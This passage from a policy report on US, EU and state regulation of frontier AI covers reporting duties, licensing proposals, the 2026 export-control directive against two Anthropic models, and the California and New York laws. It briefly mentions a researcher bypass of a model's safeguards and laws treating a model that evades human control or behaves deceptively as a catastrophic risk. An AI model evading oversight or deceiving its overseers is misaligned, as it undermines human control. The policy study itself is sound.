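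No member of Congress had voted for the reporting duty, so none had a vote to defend when Trump cancelled it. Republicans could also campaign against the duty because it came from Biden's order. A final Commerce rule would have been harder to remove, because the department would normally have had to propose the repeal and take comments on it. Commerce took more than ten months to publish its proposed rule, and the comment period closed only 101 days before Trump took office. An earlier proposal might have become a final rule in time, though a determined administration could still have repealed it.

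The reporting duty ended because the presidency changed hands and the winning party had promised to repeal the whole order, which covered far more than reporting. Company opposition doesn't explain the revocation well, because the trade associations had asked for fewer reports and better security, and Commerce could have granted both without ending the duty. Companies may have privately encouraged the promise to repeal the order, but their public comments do not show it.

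Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act, which is a separate law. A later president could order a similar survey under the Act as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

### The European duty and the number of models

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. In the example above, the developer would know from its plans that the model will pass the threshold, so it should not wait until the fifteenth day of training to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the Commission can reject this.

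A European notice has heavier consequences than the American one would have had, because it identifies the model as one whose developer must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer may therefore object to notifying the Commission mainly because of these other duties. The Act has no matching requirement to report computing clusters, so the Commission gets no regular list of the places that could train these models.

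According to the May 2026 estimates that CSIS used, about eighteen models had passed the European threshold and three had passed the American one. Few or none had passed the American threshold when Commerce proposed its rule in September 2024, about 20 months earlier.

### Secrets, ageing thresholds and fear of the next step

Competitors could use a report on a planned training run to predict when a new model will come out, and thieves could use details of a company's security. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing this information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) welcomed this protection but wanted the rule to explicitly exempt the reports from freedom of information requests.

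SIIA raised a more practical objection to Commerce's plan to collect notices by email. It warned that sending an encrypted file in one message and its password in another offers little protection once an intruder has access to the inbox, and it suggested a secure website like one the government already uses for software companies. This objection is specific, and a drafter could address it without weakening the reporting duty. The danger of keeping every leading developer's plans in one place is harder to remove, because officials can reduce it only by collecting less of the information they want.

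Critics also doubt that the number of operations is the right measure. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned the use of computing thresholds at all. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, and its developer would no longer have to report it under the American threshold. As budgets grew, other models would cross the threshold even if they posed no special danger.

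The order tried to keep the thresholds current by having Commerce update them regularly. This helps only if officials keep up, and companies have to plan around a number that may change. A better defence of the threshold is that mistakes matter less for reporting than for licensing. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer fills in some forms, whereas a licensing rule could delay its release by months. Cluster reports also partly cover models that do more of their computing while answering questions, because those models need large numbers of chips too.

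Some opponents fear that reporting will lead to control. A government with a list of developers, their training plans and the locations of their clusters could more easily run a licensing system later. The legal reply is that officials would need a new statute before they could refuse permission. But the fear has some basis, since campaigners such as Chaudhry want reporting to expand.

Reporting questions can influence companies even when the government has no power to refuse approval. SIIA objected to survey questions that focused on a "pause" in development or deployment, and wanted companies to be able to explain which safeguards they had used instead. It also said outside evaluators usually could not judge whether a model was suitable for release. A company that has to tell the government every quarter why it did not pause may feel some pressure to pause. A drafter who wants only information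 should therefore ask what the company did without implying that it should have acted differently.

### Why chip and cloud rules add opponents

Biden's order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud firms to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The firms would also have to make sure that foreign resellers checked their own customers' identities. These provisions relied on emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks rather than on the Defense Production Act. California's failed SB 1047 would also have put duties on cloud firms.

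The Commerce Department published the proposed cloud rule in January 2024. In a comment that April, SIIA (2024) argued that it was inconsistent with the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about their customers. The rule would also have required a cloud firm to drop a reseller within 30 days if it broke the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) commented separately on behalf of cloud companies, financial firms and businesses in every industry that relies on cloud services. Quarterly reports would have affected at most 15 companies, by Commerce's estimate, but customer checks could affect a cloud firm's sales worldwide.

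Chip rules also draw opposition from manufacturers and exporters. In January 2025, the National Foreign Trade Council (2025) joined associations of chip makers, manufacturers and technology companies in asking Biden to stop issuing last-minute export rules. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026), given to a Senate committee, cites an industry figure that about three-quarters of the American chip industry's sales in 2023 were outside the United States. Flynn's employer, the Information Technology Industry Council, represents chip makers, cloud firms and frontier developers. A bill that affects only chips can therefore draw opposition from an association that also speaks for AI developers.

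Flynn opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported AI chips. He accepted that companies sometimes have commercial reasons to check where their chips are, but warned that a government mandate would make foreign customers think Washington controlled American technology, at a time when European officials already feared a "kill switch". His concern about lost sales is plausible, but examples of customers refusing to buy chips with location checks would make it more convincing.

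The industry has not opposed all monitoring. TechNet (2025), another technology trade group, asked the Trump administration for "mechanisms to monitor the global flow of advanced chips" while arguing for targeted export controls over broad restrictions. Chip makers may find tracking acceptable when the likely alternative is a ban on sales.

By late 2026, that alternative had become more likely. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, using language from the Chip Security Act and three other bills. One of those bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The push gained support after allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China. The Republican Speaker of the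 House and the Democratic leader both backed adding restrictions, but Congress had not passed the final defence bill by 1 December.

The Commerce Department acted sooner, issuing an interim rule on 16 November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud firms to verify where its chips were. This requirement makes it harder to argue that location checks are impractical, but it doesn't settle who should run them or whether the government should see the results.

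## Licensing: who supported it, who opposed it, and how part of it came without a statute

A licensing rule, unlike a reporting duty, bars a company from going ahead until the regulator approves. Delay does the regulator little harm but can block a product launch, which helps explain why companies that accept reporting often fight licensing. No American statute requires a licence to train or release an AI model. In June 2026, however, the Trump administration used export-control law to force two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general launch of one of its models.

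### What a licence requires at each stage

A regulator that licenses training has to judge a plan, because the model does not exist yet. It can ask how much computing power the developer will use, how the developer will protect the weights and which tests the developer will run during training, but it can't find out what the finished model will be able to do. That uncertainty is a reason to intervene early, but it also makes it hard to know which training runs to refuse.

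Licensing a model before release gives officials much better evidence, because testers can try the finished model, but it comes too late to prevent theft of the model or its use inside the company.

A licence can also carry conditions that last after release. Anderljung and colleagues propose that when developers learn something significant about a model's abilities, they repeat their risk assessments and update its safeguards to match. A regulator could suspend the licence if the new results were bad. This works for a closed model but not for one whose weights the public has already downloaded.

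The law can also specify whether a company may proceed if the regulator has not responded. American drug law does this both ways. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law modelled on the first rule would give officials a veto and a deadline for using it, and developers could plan a launch around that date. Under the second rule, an understaffed office could delay every new model simply by being slow to review applications.

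### Support and opposition since 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI projects above a certain level of capability. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. On 25 May, Microsoft proposed licences for both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though it carries a disclaimer that their authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers.

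On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. Under it, an independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. Licence holders would have had to test models before release and report incidents, but Congress did not enact the framework.

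Investors and open-weight developers objected that licences would protect the companies asking for them. In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that some AI executives stood to profit from a government-backed cartel that kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published its models' weights, made a similar accusation that October. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argued that Altman could easily favour licensing because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars in backing.

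Altman had changed his position by 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked him at a Commerce Committee hearing what would happen if America followed the European Union in requiring prior approval for AI, and Altman answered that it would be disastrous. His reversal counts against the theory that he had supported licensing only to keep out competitors. OpenAI had more competitors in 2025 than in 2023, so on that theory licensing should have appealed to him more. He may have decided that approval would delay OpenAI's own products more than it hindered its rivals, or been adjusting to an administration that had just revoked Biden's order.

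Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead moved toward stricter regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in 2025. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He wanted outside testers to examine models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

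Amodei compared this to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. But a power to block a release is weaker than a licence if the developer may proceed when officials say nothing, and his essay leaves unclear whether it could.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation.

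### Would a licence work?

The main argument for licensing is that penalties come too late for some harms. A fine cannot retrieve published weights or undo an attack on a hospital's computers. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely available, and that models can spread quickly. If this is right, officials can do the most good by acting before a model is released.

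The capture objection depends largely on where the law sets its threshold. Few start-ups can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold covers more companies as the technology advances, eventually including smaller ones that might struggle to comply. A legislature could raise the threshold regularly, but it would then have to decide whether abilities it considered dangerous a year earlier had become acceptable or had only become more common.

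Ball's other objections concern speed. Developers update a model's weights almost weekly, so a law that licenses each model has to define when an updated model counts as a new one. If every weekly update needed a 30-day review, at least four would be under review at any time. Exempting updates would let a developer add a dangerous ability in small steps. A workable rule might require a new licence only after a large amount of extra training or a clear change in test results, though developers and officials would argue over both thresholds.

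Ball would instead let developers choose among private bodies that the government authorises to certify their safety practices. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers could try different methods, and the government would not need to employ all the experts itself. But developers could opt out. A company that expects few lawsuits would gain little from certification, and a reckless company might be the least interested in it. Certifiers could also compete for developers' business by being lenient, a problem Ball acknowledges and tries to prevent.

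In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doubts that any national regulator can control frontier AI. He argues that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for a fixed set of pre-release tests to work, and that AI development has no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant for inspectors to look for. A company training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks, from the outside, like a company forecasting the weather.

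That example is a fairly small model. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold and about a sixteenth of the American one. Runs that a licence would cover need many thousands of chips for weeks, and cloud firms and chip sellers can see some of that activity. Koonin's point becomes stronger as developers learn to get the same abilities with less computing.

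He also warns that developers could move abroad or publish their weights. A company that moved would no longer need a licence to train, but it would still need one to sell in the United States. Licensing is much harder to enforce against a foreign developer that gives its weights away. Koonin concludes that rules which slow Western companies without slowing others amount to surrender. But if American developers are ahead, even a short delay could give hospitals and banks time to repair their software before foreign models catch up, though the case for delay weakens as that lead shrinks.

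Koonin's own proposal is close to a reporting requirement. Developers would keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents, which a government body could read in confidence. He also sees merit in letting officials require precautions, as bank examiners do, but not in making developers get approval before every release.

### From Mythos to the June directive

The federal government had no general power to license models when licensing became a practical question. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the government's actions to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic voluntarily kept the model from the general public and gave it to selected partners in a programme called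 Glasswing, so that they could repair important systems first.

In May, the White House drafted an order that would have let the government have access to a model for up to 90 days before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days instead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, at first indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Politico, he later warned Trump that the testing would become licensing in practice and slow new releases. Trump withdrew the draft.

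He signed a weaker version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) cut the maximum to 30 days and kept participation voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

A rough calculation shows why companies cared about the number of days. Suppose, as before, that a new model raises a company's annual revenue of $50 billion by 10 percent. A 14-day delay would cost the company about $190 million, a 30-day delay $410 million and a 90-day delay $1.2 billion. The 30 days ran before release to trusted partners, so the public launch could come later still.

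The order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. This gave companies limited reassurance, because it applied only to that section and another clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to order Anthropic, by letter, to deny all foreign nationals access to two models. These were Mythos 5, the successor to the April model, and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards against misuse. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

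The two sides disagreed about the reason. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

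Anthropic also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. Because it said this on the day it lost two products, Amodei's proposal is less likely to have been only marketing.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved organisations. Tech Policy Press reports that the new letter also removed the licence requirement for those organisations' foreign employees and for Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed blocked for four more days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the end of the controls on both models late on 30 June, 18 days after they began.

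Mythos 5 did not become a public product. Anthropic said in a statement published by MLex (2026) that the government had cleared the model for American organisations and that the company would coordinate with officials to widen access to Glasswing partners. Anthropic had started restricting Mythos on its own in April, but by July it was working out with the government who else could have it.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, instead of the open launch it had planned. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing a Politico report, describes about 20 partners approved by the government. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only that the company had told the government who was participating. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

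The voluntary scheme from the 2 June order continued after both episodes. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

### Was this European-style licensing?

A senior AI executive, speaking anonymously to Politico in June, called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime." The comparison with Europe is wrong because the EU AI Act does not require developers to get the European Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, although the Commission can later order them to restrict or withdraw it. The Act does require a check before sale for some high-risk systems, but developers can often carry it out themselves.

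"Licensing" is a better description, particularly for Anthropic. The June letter imposed a licence requirement under export law, and the lack of a reply counted as a refusal. Axios' *AI+ Government* reached much the same conclusion at the time. OpenAI waited for clearance. It faced no published order and could in theory have refused, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's products.

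The evidence from June does not establish a "regime." The government had acted on two companies' models, and no rule specified whether other developers had to ask for permission. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, called the policy an almost complete moratorium on new releases. Any such moratorium was brief, because both companies had their main models back on general sale, or cleared for it, within 26 days of the first letter. The unpublished August framework could make the practice more regular, but companies and the public would need to see its terms to know.

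### What a statute would add

The directive took effect within hours, while a licensing statute could take years to pass and more time to implement. The table compares both with the request to OpenAI.

| | Directive to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Licensing statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Hours | Immediate, once OpenAI agreed | Months or years |
| Legal basis | Export-control law, disputed | The company's consent | An act of Congress |
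| Safety standard | Unpublished | Unpublished | Set out in the law or in agency rules |
| Company's remedy | Negotiate, or sue over the scope of export law | Refuse and risk an order | Any appeal the law provides |

Once Congress has passed a licensing law, officials could act under it as quickly as they could without one, which matters when a dangerous model is already on sale. The Center for American Progress would allow the president to restrict a model temporarily if the government discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it. It warns that without these limits, a president could, for example, block one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested.

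The directive's legal basis was weak in places. Just Security explains that Commerce had fairly regularly used similar private letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But an exported chip physically leaves the country, whereas a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The directive also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality.

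Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of foreign companies doing this. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted the existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

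This uncertainty changed what companies asked for. Executives told Politico that they found the improvised controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Paul Lekas of SIIA, the trade association that had asked Biden's Commerce Department for fewer reports, said there was "a real need for a formal process." The alternative to a law was now a private letter that could arrive at any time, rather than an unregulated market, so a predictable law was more appealing.

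Their support had limits. An OpenAI executive expected the voluntary framework to replace the crackdown, and a company can want written rules without wanting a licence. Companies had also become nervous about lobbying because they feared that pushing too hard would bring export controls or other retaliation. A policy adviser who works with major developers described them as "walking on eggshells." Broad official discretion can therefore weaken company opposition, but it also discourages companies from reporting mistakes in the government's reasoning.

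### Bills that would forbid release without permission

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they unveiled it on 23 September, although MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates its introduction to 3 September. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system.

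Developers could not get approval for superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. If it is with an average person, models already on sale could be illegal. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies that did so could be dissolved.

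An administration can often weaken a regulatory law it dislikes by leaving posts empty and rules unwritten. Under this bill, doing so would keep the pause in place, although the administration could still decline to prosecute anyone who ignored it.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. The sponsors can cite these endorsements to answer the claim that only outsiders want a ban, but the endorsements do not commit the employees' companies.

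In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar companies from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to cooperate with the tests, but the ban would not depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act would instead allow releases unless the Commerce Secretary used an emergency power to stop them.

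Any of these bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Los Angeles Times described the Sanders and Casar bill as unlikely to pass in the outgoing Republican Congress. In the next Congress, it would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has resisted much milder rules.

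## Decide what to concede: California, New York and Illinois

The state frontier laws are far less strict than licensing, and sponsors in California and New York loosened their bills further to get a governor's signature. Illinois then passed a similar law but kept an audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Sponsors in all three states had to consider a buy-off, which means giving an opponent a concession it values in return for its consent or silence. They had to judge how much of a bill a company would accept and which provisions they could cut without making the law pointless.

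### When a company should accept a compromise

Suppose a strict bill would cost a company S, and the company thinks the chance that it will pass is q. If the bill fails, the company pays nothing, so resisting it costs q × S on average. A compromise that is certain to pass would cost C. The company does better by accepting the compromise if

C < q × S

If the strict bill would cost the company $100 million (S) and the compromise $15 million (C), the company should accept the compromise only if it thinks the strict bill has more than a 15 percent chance of passing. At 10 percent, resisting costs $10 million on average, so the company should keep fighting even though the compromise is far cheaper than the original bill. At 40 percent, it would accept any compromise that cost less than $40 million, so a sponsor who offered the $15 million version conceded more than she needed to.

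Concessions therefore work only if the company expects an outcome it dislikes should there be no deal. A sponsor who removes the audit requirement from a bill that is likely to fail makes the compromise less burdensome, but a company that expects no new obligations still has no reason to accept it. She might do better to win over three more senators or point to a stricter bill in another large state.

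The fallback can also be official action against a company's products under existing powers. Having no new law then carries its own expected cost, N, and resisting costs q × S + (1 − q) × N. With q at 10 percent and N at $10 million, resisting costs $19 million on average, and the $15 million compromise becomes the better choice. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic raised N for every large developer, which is consistent with the industry's sudden interest in a formal process.

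The sponsor makes a similar calculation. If the compromise keeps 30 percent of the strict bill's safety benefit, she should prefer it when the strict bill has less than a 30 percent chance of passing. The company prefers the compromise when that chance is above 15 percent, so a deal suits both of them between 15 and 30 percent. If the compromise kept only 10 percent of the benefit, it would never suit both. The best provisions to give up are those that cost companies a lot and protect the public very little.

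Real bargaining is messier because the two sides seldom agree about q, and both have reasons to exaggerate. A company may also fear that a mild law will lead to a stricter one, and add some of the stricter law's cost to C. This is one reason companies ask for preemption in exchange for their support. A sponsor who satisfies one company still has to deal with the others, which may lose much more from the same clause.

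### A precedent from carbon permits

Climate policy is a rare case in which economists estimated what a buy-off should have cost. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit, which it can auction or give away. Either way, scarce permits raise energy prices, so customers bear part of the cost. A company that gets all its permits free still charges the higher prices and can end up richer than before.

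*Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program* (Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky, 2009) models the American economy under the emissions limits in a bill that the House passed in June 2009. It examines the eight industries that would lose the largest share of their profits if the government auctioned every permit. In the model, giving those industries less than 14 percent of all permits for free was enough to protect their profits through 2030. They needed more under some other assumptions, but never more than 25 percent.

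The House bill would have given away roughly 80 percent of permits in its early years. The European Union gave away more than 95 percent in the first phase of its system. In the model, coal mining profits in 2020 fell by 35 percent if the government auctioned every permit and rose by 141 percent if it gave them all away.

These figures exaggerate the overpayment somewhat. The bill's free permits would have gone to various groups, not only to the eight industries, and the model uses industry averages, which can hide companies with larger losses. Goulder and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work by Smith, Ross and Montgomery that put the necessary share much higher. But the gap between 14 and 80 percent is wide, and the Senate never voted on the bill, so the generosity didn't secure a law. A sponsor should therefore estimate what a company would lose before accepting its own account of what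 it needs.

Free permits also had the advantage of leaving the limit on emissions unchanged. Most concessions in AI bills lack this advantage. Deleting an audit, for example, lowers the company's costs but also reduces the public's protection. Free permits did cost the government revenue. In the model, they raised the policy's cost to 0.79 percent of GDP, compared with 0.57 percent if the government auctioned the permits and used the money to cut income taxes.

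A few concessions in AI law do resemble free permits. A developer that can black out trade secrets in a published document loses less from publishing it, and officials can still read the full text if the law lets them ask for it. New York's final law lets its regulator accept an incident report that meets an equivalent federal standard, so a company does not have to prepare two versions. A later starting date gives up a year or two of protection but leaves the duty unchanged.

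### Five versions compared

The table compares California's vetoed SB 1047 with the laws that followed it. New York's RAISE Act appears twice because the legislature passed one version and replaced it with another.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as rewritten | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Same as SB 53 | High compute threshold and $500 million in revenue |
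| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly | No | No | No | Yearly |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours; evidence of greater risk is enough | 15 days; usually after an injury | 72 hours; evidence of greater risk is enough | 72 hours; usually after an injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
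| Start | 2025, with audits from 2026 | January 2026 | 90 days after signing | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

SB 1047's fines would have been $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, the same amounts that New York's legislature chose a year later. On fines and unsafe releases, the RAISE Act as passed was close to the bill Newsom had rejected.

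### SB 1047: concessions that won over one company

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill placed duties on cloud firms as well as AI developers, which gave both a reason to oppose it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also urged Governor Newsom or the legislature to reject it.

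Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made certain changes, and in August he accepted many of them. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges against developers that lied to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate the risks it addressed.

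The concessions met Anthropic's objections better than those of other developers. The bill kept the shutdown duty, although it exempted copies outside the developer's control, and it kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both provisions threatened the business of open-weight developers such as Meta. These companies had little reason to settle, especially since they had reason to think q was low. Newsom had warned publicly about overregulating AI and had not committed to signing the bill.

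CSIS notes that after the veto Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, published in June 2025, which emphasised transparency and proposed outside evaluations of models. Wiener could now start from a report that the governor himself had requested.

### SB 53: a law close to what companies already did

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. It contained no ban on release. In place of the shutdown duty, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but the final law left that out too. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small start-ups, and this had risen to $500 million by the time the bill passed.

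Wiener added the audit requirement in July 2025, after the expert report appeared. The legislature removed it within a few months, before sending the bill to Newsom.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it before it passed. In August it had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code or agreed to testing with the federal government. The final law granted a small part of this request by allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports. OpenAI welcomed that provision after Newsom signed the bill, and Meta called the law a positive step. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill, so the trade associations resisted it for longer than some of the companies they represented.

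Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The inequality helps explain why so few developers opposed SB 53 to the end. The veto had made a strict law in California less likely, which should have made companies less willing to compromise. But C had fallen even further. A developer that already published a safety framework had to pay for some lawyers and an incident-reporting procedure, and it risked a $1 million fine. Even a small chance of a stricter law could justify accepting those costs.

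### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's bill lost provisions both before and after the legislature voted on it. An early Senate version required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers. It also required a company to write a safety protocol before training the model that would qualify it as a large developer. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had none of these three provisions.

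The passed version also narrowed a developer's responsibility for harm done by others. The early print counted harm that the developer's activities had made substantially easier to inflict. The passed version counted it only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the harm was foreseeable, and better safeguards could reasonably have prevented it.

Later accounts often say the audit requirement was removed after the bill passed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York passed an audit requirement that was then removed through months of negotiation and heavy industry influence. The bill that passed had no such requirement, so Governor Kathy Hochul could not have taken it out. If lobbying removed the requirement, it did so by influencing legislators before the bill passed.

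The RAISE Act could still change after New York's legislature passed it. A governor of New York can offer to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it in the next session, and can veto it if they refuse. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (Lapowsky, 2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed to delete the whole text and replace it with California's law almost word for word. An unnamed source described her message as "Take it or leave it." She had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill.

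Hochul's draft set the maximum fine at $1 million. Lawmakers won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that developers' plans must explain in detail how they will "handle" risks, instead of how they would "approach" them, as in the draft. Lawmakers also got a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. She signed the original bill in December 2025 and the replacement text on 27 March 2026.

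The rewrite cut both fines by 90 percent, but removing the ban on unsafe releases probably mattered more. The hypothetical company from earlier, with $50 billion in revenue, would lose $1.25 billion if approval delayed its new model by three months, so neither a $10 million fine nor a $1 million fine would make it wait. Under the passed version, however, New York's attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to stop the violation. The enforcement section of the replacement text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists only money penalties.

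The ban had also covered a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, because the passed version defined that use as deployment. The replacement counts only giving the model to others as deployment. In return, large developers must cover catastrophic risk from internal use in the quarterly summaries they file with the state.

The replacement also changed what companies have to report. Under the passed version, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The replacement uses California's definition, under which a theft counts only once it has led to death or injury. Some deceptive behaviour by a model still counts before anyone is hurt, but officials may learn of a theft only after the thieves have used the model.

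The new size test leaves out companies that spend heavily on training but have relatively little revenue. The passed version would have fully covered a developer that had spent $2 billion on training and earned $100 million in revenue. Under the replacement, that developer has to publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but the main fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The replacement also drops a clause on smaller models trained on a frontier model's answers. Lapowsky's sources said the clause was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

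A few provisions became stricter. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50, and the definition now includes a model that evades human control. Large developers also have to pay for the new office's work. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that New York's regulator can write rules directly, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions. The New York office could use that power to restore some detail that the rewrite removed, but it probably could not reinstate a ban that the legislature had deleted.

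### Why Hochul weakened the bill

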